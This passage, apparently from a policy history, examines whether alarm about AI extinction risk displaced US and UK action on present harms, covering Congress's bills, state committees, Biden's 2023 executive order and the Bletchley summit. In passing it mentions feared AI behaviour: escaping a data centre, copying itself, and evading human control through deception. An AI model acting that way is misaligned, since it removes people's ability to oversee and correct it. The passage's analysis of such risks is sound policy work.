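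Most accountability researchers and civil rights groups were disappointed by the plan. Miller and Hendrix quote Haven calling it "a warmed-over white paper" and Venkatasubramanian complaining of "superficial lip service" to civil rights and bias. Maya Wiley, who leads the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and had attended the first forum, told Roll Call that the plan was almost entirely about investment that would strengthen Big Tech. Some were more favorable, including Chris Lewis of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, who welcomed the plan's attention to bias and its support for a privacy law.

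Safety groups didn't get what they wanted either. The Center for AI Policy's *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024) said that the roadmap "has no destination" and complained that a year of listening had produced no draft legislation. Tegmark's *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) welcomed the roadmap's recognition of the risks of AGI but asked for regulation as soon as possible. If extinction risk had displaced present harms in Schumer's process, its advocates should have achieved more. Lawfare reported that Schumer replied to such criticism by saying the roadmap was meant to inform committees, not to produce legislation itself.

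### The shadow report

On 20 May a coalition of accountability groups responded with *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (Accountable Tech, AI Now and others, 2024). EPIC (2024), a privacy organisation that helped write this "shadow report", counted 53 organisations and individual advocates behind it. The report gathers 206 studies, articles and other resources under eleven headings, including racial justice, immigration, labour, privacy, competition and climate change. Many of these resources predate ChatGPT. The coalition argued that Congress had enough evidence to legislate before the first forum met.

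Accountable Tech, AI Now and others blame the industry for the result. They say that senators listened to self-serving figures such as Musk, Altman and Ton-That while academics, unions and civil society were marginal, and that the forums used up a crucial period in which Congress could have acted. AI Now's co-directors, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, called the forums "a stalling tactic". These critics attribute the displacement of legislation on present harms to a year of closed meetings rather than to extinction-risk advocacy.

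Some of the coalition's evidence is good. The number of organisations lobbying the federal government on AI rose from 158 in 2022 to 460 in 2023, according to figures Roll Call took from the research group OpenSecrets, though they included groups such as AARP, which represents older Americans. Other claims need correcting. The coalition says 41% of participants in the nine forums had ties to the technology industry, but this matches Miller's count after six forums. It also says the forum on high-impact uses included no critics of law enforcement technology. But Surya Mattu attended, and the shadow report's own bibliography lists an investigation he co-wrote into biased software for predicting future criminals.

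Extinction risk does not appear in the report's executive summary or in its account of how the roadmap came about. Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker, who had both attacked talk of extinction in 2023, signed the report. Myers West had also warned, in an article on the AI Now Institute's website, that "fear-mongering about future AI harms can distract" from what lawmakers could do now. If the coalition's 53 members had thought that extinction risk was the main reason the Senate neglected present harms, the report was an obvious place to say so, though a coalition may leave out points on which its members differ.

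## Bills introduced and laws passed

Members of Congress wrote AI bills before Schumer's forums had finished. By 24 October 2023, the day of the second forum, *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI (118th)* (Lenhart, 2023) had listed dozens of bills related to generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. Anna Lenhart, a policy fellow at George Washington University, had made a similar list for the Congress of 2021–22, so she was well placed to see what had changed.

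### "Near-term" and "existential" risks

Lenhart saw the biggest change in how people described the risks. Earlier bills had mostly dealt with discrimination, privacy, manipulation, harmful content, market power and opaque systems. In 2023 people began calling these "near-term risks", as opposed to "existential risks" such as an AI that escapes its data centre or takes control of the human species. Lenhart thought the new bills acknowledged both kinds of risk, but in a scattered way.

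People who track legislation professionally had therefore adopted terms from the extinction debate. Critics had reason to dislike the new terms, since a bill on biased lending now had to compete with something that sounded far worse. But the bills changed less than the terms did. The inventory contains 42 bills, counting a House bill and its Senate companion as one, and 15 of them are reintroductions from earlier Congresses. Three of the 42 (7%) are mainly about catastrophic risk. Two of these, from Senators Ed Markey and Ted Budd, concern biological and chemical weapons. The third would bar federal spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. Six bills would require labels on AI-generated content or ban deceptive fakes in elections.

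Lenhart found that members had reintroduced old bills on data protection and competition but had introduced no new ones, which is consistent with the claim that extinction-risk advocacy displaced work on present harms. However, she linked the lack of new competition bills to the departure from the House of David Cicilline, who had led the push for antitrust reform. Privacy legislation had also failed before, including a broad bill that died in 2022, and work on it continued after the extinction statement. On 27 July 2023, a Senate committee revised a children's online privacy bill so that companies could use audio files only for the stated purpose and would then have to delete them.

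Lenhart thought Congress meant to address long-term threats partly through commissions, reports and task forces, which seemed reasonable to her at that stage. The Markey–Budd bills fit this description, as does a proposal from Ted Lieu and three House colleagues for a national commission whose tasks would include "long-term guardrails". Members also proposed studies of present harms. Michael Bennet's ASSESS AI Act would have created a task force on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties and required it to recommend standards for the government's use of facial recognition.

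Lenhart also warned Congress against asking underfunded, understaffed agencies for work they had already started or completed. Such requests could displace other work in a way that a count of bills would not show, since an official who spends a month on a report about engineered viruses has less time for discrimination complaints.

The inventory leaves out bills on intellectual property, semiconductors, media literacy, financial services and the workforce. Several of these subjects concern present harms, so the inventory probably undercounts bills on such harms. For example, it omits bills that senators introduced in 2023 on software that monitors workers and software that dismisses them.

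### Seven proposals and what happened to them

The first five proposals in the table deal with present harms. The last two are the Markey–Budd bills and the licensing plan from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley.

| Proposal | Date in 2023 | Main sponsors | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Spying Bosses Act | 2 February | Bob Casey and four other Democrats | Stayed in committee |
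| No Robot Bosses Act | July | Bob Casey | Did not become law |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act | 21 September | 12 Democratic senators | Stayed in committee |
| Facial Recognition Act | October | Ted Lieu | Did not become law |
| Eliminating BIAS Act | December | Ed Markey | Did not become law |
| Two biosecurity bills | July | Ed Markey (Democrat) and Ted Budd (Republican) | Did not become law, but a committee used part of one in another bill |
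| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | September | Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) and Josh Hawley (Republican) | Remained a proposal |

The Algorithmic Accountability Act is the best test of whether attention was diverted, of the bills in this group, because it is older than the extinction campaign. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission to require assessments of automated systems that help decide who gets a job, a home or a loan. Ron Wyden and Cory Booker first proposed it in the Senate in 2019, and it never got past committee, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Wyden Reintroduces AI Bias Bill*. They brought it back in September 2023 with Representative Yvette Clarke. In their announcement, *Wyden, Booker and Clarke Introduce Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Senator Wyden's office, 2023), they pointed out that the bill also applied to new generative systems, thus using the interest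 in ChatGPT to promote a bill on bias.

LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023) lists 12 Senate sponsors, none of them Republican, and no action after the bill went to the Commerce Committee. The bill had stalled in much the same way in 2019, before ChatGPT or the extinction statement existed. Because Republicans controlled the House, the lack of a Republican sponsor in the Senate was already an obvious obstacle, though one could argue that ChatGPT gave the bill its best chance in years and that talk of extinction spoiled it.

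Martin Heinrich, one of the 12 sponsors, co-hosted Schumer's forums and had a Horizon fellow on his staff. Whatever the fellow advised, Heinrich still supported a bill on biased algorithms. His support is only modest evidence against displacement, because adding a name to a bill requires little of a senator, and there is no evidence that any of the 12 pressed the committee for a vote.

Bloomberg Government's *‘Robot Bosses’ Spur Lawmaker Push to Police AI Job Surveillance* reported that Casey's two new bills would require employers to disclose how they monitor workers, stop collecting data on off-duty workers, and involve a human in every employment decision. The bills would also create a Labor Department division to enforce the rules. Casey introduced the No Robot Bosses Act about seven weeks after the extinction statement, in the same week as a bill for a task force on workplace surveillance,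 according to Axios' *Bills of the week* (2023). The statement evidently did not stop a senator from proposing new rules on present harms, though neither bill became law.

### Two bills before one committee

The Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions received both the Stop Spying Bosses Act, which addressed a present harm, and one of the Markey–Budd bills, which addressed a catastrophic risk. Unusually, the two bills competed for the same senators' time.

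Senators Markey and Budd wanted the health department to assess whether AI, including open-source models, could help someone develop new pathogens or chemical weapons, and to prepare a strategy for such threats. *Sens. Markey, Budd Announce Legislation to Assess Health Security Risks of AI* (2023), from Markey's office, said the announcement followed increasing warnings about AI and weapons. *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bills to Prepare for AI Threats*, from Budd's office, used the phrase "potential catastrophic threats". Warnings about catastrophe therefore seem likely to have helped produce these bills, although not all warnings about weapons came from people worried about extinction.

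Neither bill had advanced on its own by the spring of 2024, according to ProPublica's *Stop Spying Bosses Act* (2023) and *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023). But the committee advanced language drawn from the biosecurity bill as part of a bill to renew a pandemic preparedness law. This language would have the National Academies, which advise the government on science, report on the health risks of AI, according to *HELP Committee Advances Senator Markey's Provisions to Guard Against Health Risks*, from Senator Markey's office.

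A critic could fairly count this as a small win for catastrophic risk over workers' privacy. However, the biosecurity bill had a Republican sponsor and could be added to a larger health bill, advantages that had nothing to do with extinction talk. It also called for a report, while Casey's bill would have put new duties on employers, which businesses were likely to resist. Casey's bill had been with the committee for more than five months when the biosecurity bill arrived, so the senators had time to take it up before they had any catastrophic-risk bill to consider.

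The two concerns also had some of the same supporters. Lieu had signed the extinction statement and sponsored the bill on nuclear launches with Markey and a Republican colleague. He also sponsored the Facial Recognition Act, which would have limited how police use the technology. Markey followed his biosecurity bills with the Eliminating BIAS Act, which would require federal agencies that use algorithms to have civil rights offices to deal with bias. He was still working on present harms in 2026, when he and Democratic colleagues revived both of Casey's workplace bills, according to his office's *Senators Markey and Schatz Introduce No Robot Bosses Act* (2026).

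Lieu was one of the members of Congress more likely to drop present harms because of extinction risk, and he did not. But two energetic legislators are not enough to show how Congress as a whole behaved, and both might have done more on facial recognition or bias without the extinction debate.

### What the licensing plan covered

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework on 8 September 2023. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year. A year later the framework was still a proposal, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), which summarised a copy from September 2024.

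The plan covered more than the dispute about it suggested. An independent body would have licensed advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. A company like Clearview AI might therefore have needed a licence. Lenhart also lists a right to human review of critical decisions, consumer control over personal data, access for outside researchers and a public record of serious incidents. The first two closely resemble protections in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

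Senators who had held a hearing about catastrophic risk in July included older demands about present harms in their September plan, which looks more like expanding the agenda than displacing those harms from it. But covering more harms does not resolve Deborah Raji's objection that only some companies could meet a licensing requirement.

Some support for licensing came from the network that Politico had described. The executive director of CSET, the Georgetown centre that Open Philanthropy had funded heavily, told a House committee in June that the country might need a new body to license AI software. CSET recalled this testimony when it analysed the framework. But other senators saw licences as a way to control large companies. Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed that dominant online platforms, whose power accountability researchers had long complained about, should need a licence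 to operate. Each year, the platforms' executives would have to certify that their company was complying with rules on competition, data protection, transparency and national security.

### No AI bills enacted, but many provisions

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute that works on elections and civil liberties, counted more than 150 AI bills in the 118th Congress, none of which became law. Longterm Wiki's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* reproduces the introduction to the Center's list. The list includes bills that would restrict AI, require tests or labels, create a regulator or make companies liable, and others that would only tell the government to study AI or use more of it.

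Congress passed none of these bills, so the count cannot show which kind fared worse. It does show that Congress did not pass a law on extinction risk in place of one on bias, which would have been the simplest form of displacement. Critics may still be right that extinction risk took up members' time, since members could have spent months on biosecurity or licensing without passing anything.

The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* found 147 AI-related documents in laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. This differs from the previous count because AGORA, a collection of AI laws, rules and standards, treats either a whole law or one section of a much longer law as a document. Of the 147 documents, 111 (76%) come from the annual defence authorisation acts, which run to hundreds of sections. The other 36 come from 19 other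 laws.

The Brennan Center counted standalone AI bills. AGORA also includes AI provisions in broader laws, such as a section of a defence act that sets up a trial of AI for planning aerial refuelling, and it covers a longer period. Both counts can be right, because Congress regularly put AI provisions into defence law even though the 118th Congress passed none of the AI bills on the Brennan list.

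These provisions mostly concern subjects other than extinction. The Emerging Technology Observatory tagged each document with the risks it covers, and security was the most common, followed by reliability and safety. More than half of the security documents deal with cybersecurity. Some safety documents address catastrophic risks, for example through a review of ways to protect against biological attacks that use AI, while others cover military vehicles that must navigate without GPS. The documents on rights violations include some on deepfakes, the online exploitation of soldiers' personal data, and Chinese companies involved in the repression in Xinjiang. Most of the 147 documents order studies, fund research or bring people together, and very few place binding requirements on AI systems.

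The observatory is part of CSET, which has ties to Open Philanthropy. Those ties might have inclined its researchers to look for catastrophic risk, but they mostly found military logistics and computer security. A researcher from a civil rights group might have tagged some documents differently, but three-quarters of the documents would still come from defence acts.

Defence acts have also carried protections against present harms. The Advancing American AI Act, which became law as part of the defence act for 2023, directed the Department of Homeland Security to consider privacy, civil rights and civil liberties when it buys and uses AI. President Biden signed that defence act in December 2022, just before the extinction campaign began, and it contains more of AGORA's AI provisions than any other. Lenhart reported that many sponsors of the 2023 bills were trying to get their proposals into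 the next defence act. If proposals on extinction risk displaced proposals on present harms in enacted law, they probably did so in this competition for space. Checking this would require comparing the amendments members offered with those in the final act. The observatory's totals cannot show this, because they combine five years and include only what passed.

### The subjects of 1,804 bills

Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025) sorted 1,804 bills by subject in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, a collaboration between Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Members of Congress introduced 240 of the bills and state legislators introduced 1,564, all between January 2023 and April 2025.

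To sort the bills by subject, the researchers first used software to find groups of words that often appear together, such as "facial", "recognition", "enforcement" and "search". They then combined the resulting 12 groups by hand into seven subjects. A bill counted towards a subject if the software gave it at least a 25% probability of belonging there, so one bill could count towards several. The last two columns of the table show how each year's bills, federal and state combined, divided among the subjects.

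| Subject | Bills in Congress | State bills | Share in 2023 | Share in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task forces on AI | 122 | 409 | 27% | 26% |
| Education | 58 | 277 | 13% | 14% |
| Deepfakes and other generated content | 45 | 497 | 18% | 33% |
| Consumer protection and audits | 31 | 288 | 16% | 11% |
| Health | 19 | 170 | 9% | 8% |
| Law enforcement and facial recognition | 11 | 133 | 12% | 4% |
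| Social media | 10 | 96 | 4% | 4% |

None of the seven subjects is catastrophic risk. Bills on it could still have been introduced, because the software forms a group only when many bills have similar wording. The Markey–Budd bills would probably fall under task forces or health, and a Vermont bill on "inherently dangerous" AI systems counts as consumer protection. But if extinction risk had dominated bill drafting, it should have formed its own group, as social media did with only 106 bills.

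Congress strongly favored studying AI. Task forces were the subject of 51% of federal AI bills, compared with 26% of state bills. Only 11 federal bills in more than two years dealt with law enforcement. Accountability researchers could reasonably find this disappointing, but favoring studies also delays action on catastrophic risk.

From 2023 to 2024, the share of bills on law enforcement and facial recognition fell from 12% to 4%, and the share on consumer protection fell from 16% to 11%. The share on deepfakes and other generated content rose from 18% to 33%. If another subject displaced surveillance, it was deepfakes, which are also a present harm and were an obvious worry in an election year. The shift was mostly in percentages, since the number of law enforcement bills fell only slightly and the number of consumer protection bills rose. Nearly nine in ten of all the bills came from the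 states, so the trend is weak evidence about Congress.

The sorting has some odd results. The education group includes a Texas resolution congratulating a high school team on winning an agricultural issues contest, and the health group includes a Virginia bill on clergy visits to patients. Small differences between subjects are therefore not very reliable.

The study also comes from one side of the dispute. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had warned in 2023 that Congress might get only "one shot" at AI, is one of its five authors. He also co-wrote *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026), the article that presented the study to the public. The search terms included "facial recognition" but not "biological weapon" or "extinction". This probably had little effect on which bills were included, because any bill containing "artificial intelligence"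 qualified anyway, apart from budget bills and those from Puerto Rico. The data did not prove that extinction risk had displaced the researchers' concerns, and the researchers did not claim that it had.

Pham and colleagues also traced who writes the text of bills by looking for sentences that closely match model bills from outside groups. Markey's AI Civil Rights Act of September 2024, which the ACLU endorsed, follows almost section by section a model that the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law had published in December 2023. So accountability groups, as well as safety groups, offered Congress ready-made proposals. Several state bills on automated decisions shared language with a model that Workday, a company that sells human resources software, had reportedly promoted. The researchers point out that similar wording does not show who copied whom, but it suggests that companies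 selling hiring software are another possible source of diluted rules on it.

### What state committees worried about

State governments are a useful comparison because their officials saw the same headlines about extinction, but Politico's account of fellows and grants was about Washington. By 2025, 31 states had set up committees to study AI, and 18 had published reports. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur et al., 2026) recorded every risk that these reports explicitly mentioned and compared the results with the AI Risk Repository, a collection of risks from 65 research documents.

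| Risk | State reports that mention it | Research documents that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 61% | 70% |
| Unequal performance for different groups | 50% | 17% |
| Misinformation | 44% | 46% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 57% |
| Concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits | 16% | 41% |
| AI that pursues its own goals against human interests | 0% | 48% |

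The study's text gives 13% for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, but its table gives 16%. The 16% is probably right, since three of 18 reports is just under 17% and no whole number of reports comes to 13%.

All but one of the 18 reports appeared in 2023 or later. Most mentioned discrimination, but none mentioned the loss of control that the extinction statement had made famous. Publicity about extinction was evidently not enough, by itself, to put the subject on a government committee's agenda. The reports don't settle what happened in Congress, where catastrophic risk had the support of paid staff and well-connected advocates as well as publicity. Counting mentions also treats a report that gave discrimination one sentence the same as one that gave it a chapter, and the researchers found much of the discussion of risks cursory.

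One of the study's six authors works at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, and the study argues for more attention to the social effects of AI. It nevertheless describes severe but unlikely dangers as "significantly underemphasized" in the committees' reports. It also found that the reports discussed AI's benefits more than its risks in every sector examined, including farming, where they mentioned no risks.

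The committees' sources of advice may help explain this. New Jersey said it wanted to prioritize underserved communities, but of the 35 outside participants who informed its committee, 19 came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups.

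## Executive action: the US order of October 2023 and the UK summit

Congress passed no AI bill in this period, but President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, five months after the extinction statement. If the extinction campaign changed federal policy, the order should show its effects. The official text, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is 36 pages long. If the campaign diverted attention from present harms, the order's protections would be weaker than those promised a year earlier in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

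### The order section by section

In the Congressional Research Service report *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, Harris and Jaikaran (2024) counted the tasks in each section of the order.

| Section | Tasks | Main instructions to agencies |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Safety and security | 27 | Write testing guidelines, collect reports from developers of very large models, study weapons risks, work out how to label AI-generated content |
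| 6. Workers | 4 | Report on job losses, publish good practice for employers, issue guidance on pay for monitored workers |
| 7. Equity and civil rights | 9 | Report on AI in criminal justice, issue guidance on hiring, housing and public benefits |
| 8. Consumers, patients, passengers and students | 9 | Plan for AI in health care, track clinical errors, advise schools and the transport sector |
| 9. Privacy | 6 | Review the personal data that agencies buy, seek comments on privacy assessments, fund research |
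| 10. Government use | 29 | Set minimum practices for federal AI, appoint chief AI officers, hire specialists |

Sections 6 to 9, which are mostly about present harms, together have 28 tasks and take up about eight pages. Section 4 has 27 tasks and is also about eight pages long. The table leaves out section 5, whose 21 tasks promote innovation through measures such as faster visas for AI experts, and section 11, on work with other countries.

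Only part of section 4 is about catastrophic risk. Six of its 27 tasks concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and seven concern cyber defence and critical infrastructure such as power grids. Another four deal with AI-generated content, including ways to stop image generators from producing child sexual abuse material, which is a present harm. The order comes closest to extinction risk in its definition of the models it treats as dangerous, which gives as one of three examples a model that could evade human control through deception.

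Section 7 covers much of what accountability researchers had been asking for. The Attorney General had a year to report on AI in sentencing, bail, parole, police surveillance and crime prediction, and to recommend limits on its use. The housing department had 180 days to explain how tenant screening systems might break the law. The health department had the same time to publish a plan for states that use algorithms to administer benefits. The plan was to cover notifying recipients about such systems, checking for unjust denials and letting people appeal to a human reviewer, which are the safeguards that the Dutch families accused of fraud had needed.

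The section on workers is thinner. Biden asked for two reports on job losses and for principles for employers that use AI to monitor or assess staff. The Labor Department also had to make clear that employers who monitor people with AI must still pay them for all the hours they work. The principles were voluntary, whereas Senator Casey's bills would have required employers to disclose their monitoring.

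Section 8 required the health department to set up a programme to record clinical errors caused by AI, including those that harm patients through bias. Section 9 required the budget office to examine the personal data that agencies buy, including from data brokers, except data bought for national security purposes. Most of the rest of section 9 covered research and technical guidelines, and it set no new limit on what data companies may collect.

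### Reports from developers, guidance for everyone else

Section 4 contains the order's most direct demand on private companies. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defence, to require reports to the Commerce Department from companies that were developing or intended to develop very large models. The reports had to cover the companies' training plans, how they protected the models' weights (the numbers that determine what a model does), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

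Until the government wrote guidance on such tests, companies had to report any they had run on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software or tools to influence events, and a model's potential to copy itself. Bias was not among the four, although the order's definition of red-teaming mentions discriminatory outputs.

The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. Running at its theoretical maximum, such a cluster would take about 12 days to reach the higher threshold. Harris and Jaikaran cite estimates that no model had yet crossed that threshold and that GPT-4 was just below it. So the strictest rule in the order covered future models, and the order had no equivalent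 rule for the hiring software and facial recognition already in use.

This part of the order also shows the clearest signs of the safety network's influence. RAND staff reportedly helped to draft it, and its rule on computing clusters resembles what RAND's Jeff Alstott had recommended to senators six weeks earlier. But the order left out the independent assessors he had also wanted, so a company that submitted its reports could still train and release its model. The order also did not include the licensing that Deborah Raji had feared.

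Most of the order's text on civil rights and labour asks for reports or guidance, which don't bind companies. One reason is that laws on these subjects already existed. A landlord whose screening software discriminates may be breaking the Fair Housing Act, so guidance from the housing department explains a duty that courts can already enforce. No comparable law covered models that might help someone make a virus, so Biden had to find a legal basis for regulating them. Another reason is that presidents have limited power over independent regulators. The order could only "encourage" the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to make lenders check their models for bias.

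These reasons don't fully explain why the administration used a stronger tool against one catastrophic risk than against a present harm. To reduce the risk of engineered pathogens, Biden told agencies that fund life-science research to require, as a condition of their grants, that researchers buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a screening framework. He could have attached similar conditions to federal contracts with companies that use AI in hiring. Instead he gave the Labor Department a year to publish guidance for contractors. A 1965 order already barred contractors from discriminating, but guidance did not require them to test their software.

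The deadlines were uneven too. *By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), divided the order into 150 requirements. In the safety section, 90% had a fixed deadline, compared with 64% in the civil rights section and 50% in the sections on workers and privacy. Deadlines matter because the institute's researchers had found that agencies carried out tasks with deadlines in earlier AI orders at a considerably higher rate, or at least that outsiders could verify more of them. Some of the tasks without deadlines called for continuing work, which a single date would not suit. When the institute sorted the requirements by subject instead of by section, equity and civil rights was one of the largest groups.

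### Binding rules for the government's own AI

Section 10 did most to turn the Blueprint into enforceable policy. It told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, to write rules for federal AI systems that affect people's rights or safety. The order listed practices that the rules should require where appropriate, and said that they came from the Blueprint and from the voluntary risk-management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology:

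- consult the public and check the quality of the data
- look for discrimination and reduce it
- tell people that an agency is using AI
- keep monitoring the system once it is in use
- give people who receive an adverse decision a human review and a remedy

OMB published draft guidance on federal agencies' use of AI on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, and took comments until 5 December, according to OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), a memorandum from the office's director, is the final version. It came out on 28 March 2024, the day it was due. Agencies had to apply the minimum practices by 1 December 2024 or stop using the AI, as the World Privacy Forum's *Initial Analysis of the new U.S. governance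 for Federal Agency use* explains. They also had to list their uses of AI every year, identify those that affected rights or safety, and report on risks such as unequal outcomes.

Unlike the order, the memo also covered independent regulators. It applied to AI that agencies used in law enforcement, but with large gaps. AI in national security systems was exempt, and the order left it to a separate memorandum. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies did not have to publicly list their individual uses of AI. An agency's chief AI officer could waive some of the practices for a particular system. Young also states that the memo creates no rights for the public, so if a federal algorithm wrongly refused someone a benefit, that person could not sue the agency for ignoring the memo.

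Even with those gaps, this is the best evidence against displacement in the executive branch. By a year and a half after the non-binding Blueprint, and after a year of warnings about extinction, several of the Blueprint's protections had become compulsory for federal agencies.

It is harder to say whether the alarm about extinction helped. A 2020 law required OMB to issue a memo on federal AI, including ways to identify and reduce discriminatory effects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Officials therefore had a reason to write such rules before ChatGPT was released. The campaign may have added urgency or made no difference to this part of the order.

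The rules did not apply to private employers, landlords, or city and state police departments. They were also easy to undo. After Trump revoked the order, OMB replaced the memo in April 2025.

### The voluntary commitments of July 2023

Critics had a stronger case against the voluntary commitments that the White House announced on 21 July 2023 than against the order issued three months later. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to test whether their models could help with biological or chemical weapons, find ways into computer systems, control physical equipment or make copies of themselves. This partly supports Alex Hanna and Emily Bender's complaint about hints of an apocalypse.

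But the same list of tests included bias and discrimination. The companies promised to report publicly on their models' effects on fairness, support research on bias and privacy, and develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images. The document addressed present harms, though a reader could easily remember only the part about self-copying machines.

The scope of the commitments is a stronger reason to criticize them than their tone. Most applied only to generative models more powerful than any that companies had yet released, so a firm could keep every promise and do nothing about a chatbot already on sale. The commitments did not cover tenant screening, workplace monitoring or police facial recognition, and most companies that sell such products had not been asked to sign.

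The order's reporting duty then made part of this bargain compulsory for developers of the largest models, while the promise to research bias remained voluntary. Critics can fairly object to this, but their objection is narrower than the claim that the White House had forgotten present harms.

### What regulators did about existing systems

Regulators did not need a new law or an executive order to act against products that broke existing rules. On 25 April 2023, between the pause letter and the extinction statement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission said jointly that they would enforce the laws against discrimination when companies used automated systems. Their work continued after the statement:

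- **Hiring.** In August the employment commission settled with iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, which agreed to pay $365,000. The commission had accused it of programming its software to reject older applicants automatically.
- **Lending.** In September the consumer bureau told lenders that they must give people specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit, even when a complex algorithm made the decision.
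- **Facial recognition.** In December the FTC announced that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid would be banned from using the technology for surveillance for five years. The agency said that Rite Aid's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and that it did so more often in Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

In May 2023 the White House asked workers and employers for evidence about software that tracks staff, but the federal government issued no binding rule on worker monitoring that year.

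These cases show that regulators did not abandon present harms, but they are weak evidence of what regulators would otherwise have done. The employment commission had sued iTutorGroup in 2022, and the FTC's complaint against Rite Aid concerned conduct that ended in 2020. Investigations take years, so a change of priorities in the summer of 2023 might not affect settlements until much later.

New rules and guidance would respond faster. TRP's tracker of federal activity, dated January 2024, lists three pieces of guidance on algorithmic discrimination and two proposed rules that mention it, all from 2022. The only proposed rule it lists from 2023 came from the Securities and Exchange Commission and concerned conflicts of interest at brokers and investment advisers. But the tracker is incomplete. It omits, for example, the consumer bureau's September 2023 notice to lenders and the employment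 commission's May 2023 guidance on bias in hiring software. Including those two largely removes the apparent drop in guidance, which a critic could otherwise take as a sign that work on discrimination slowed once extinction became a topic.

### Praise and complaints

Many accountability researchers liked the order. Joy Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive" and welcomed an approach that covered the whole range of AI's effects. Arvind Narayanan and his co-writers, who had worried that fear of catastrophe would lead to limits on openly released models, thought the order was on balance good news for openness. It asked only for a consultation and a report on such models.

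Turner Lee and Malamud (2024), in *How Congress can secure Biden's AI legacy*, called the order a substantial step forward that put many of the Blueprint's principles into practice. They wrote for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, and Nicol Turner Lee had been a guest at one of Schumer's forums. They worried mainly that the policy might remain "toothless and transitory" without a law, because its standards were enforceable only on federal agencies and the next president could reverse them. The point about enforcement is slightly too broad, since the reporting duty did bind developers, but it fits the protections against discrimination well.

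Other critics thought the order focused too much on how people use AI and too little on the data and methods behind it. Civil liberties groups objected to the leeway it allowed for national security and the police. On the safety side, the commentary *On the Executive Order* described the order as mostly a demand for reports from within the government. Both camps noticed that little of the text required anyone outside the government to act differently.

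Accountability researchers rarely complained that extinction risk had pushed out their concerns. This is useful evidence because they had warned of that outcome for months and had every reason to point it out. But it is not conclusive, because they had waited years for a president to act on bias and may have praised the order without mentioning what they thought they had lost.

### The UK summit of November 2023

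The critics' case is strongest in Britain. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety on 7 June 2023, eight days after the extinction statement. The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The government limited it to "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and to two kinds of danger, misuse (for example in biological or cyber attacks) and loss of control.

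The first day of the UK summit had four roundtables on risk. The first three covered misuse, unpredictable leaps in what models can do, and loss of control. Only the fourth, on the integration of frontier AI into society, dealt with democracy, civil rights, fairness and equality. By comparison, one of Schumer's nine forums was about long-term risk.

Just before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals protested in an open letter to Sunak, coordinated by the Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and the campaign group Connected by Data. The letter called the summit a "missed opportunity" and said that it shut out the communities and workers most affected by AI while focusing on remote existential risks. As examples of what the summit neglected, it cited people fired or unfairly profiled for a loan by an algorithm.

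The organisers had explained in advance that they did not mean to minimise misinformation, bias or the automation of jobs, but considered these "best addressed by the existing international processes that are underway" and by each country's own institutions. There is some sense in this, because no single government could contain a virus designed with a model's help once it crossed borders, whereas a country can ban biased hiring software by itself. International meetings on the environment likewise tend to focus more on climate than on litter.

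The division is not as neat as the organisers suggested, however. OpenAI's use of contractors in Kenya and Clearview AI's work in Ukraine show that present harms can cross borders too. In a March 2023 policy paper, the British government had decided against new AI legislation for the time being and asked existing regulators to apply principles that had no statutory force. Leaving bias to domestic bodies therefore meant relying on rules that the government had chosen not to strengthen.

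So extinction and other catastrophic risks dominated an important official meeting, by design and soon after the campaign's best-known statement. It is less clear what the meeting displaced. Without the alarm about advanced AI, Sunak might have hosted no summit, or he might have hosted a broader one, in which case present harms lost three roundtables. At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that mentioned bias and privacy as well as possible catastrophic harm, but it did not commit them to a particular law on either.

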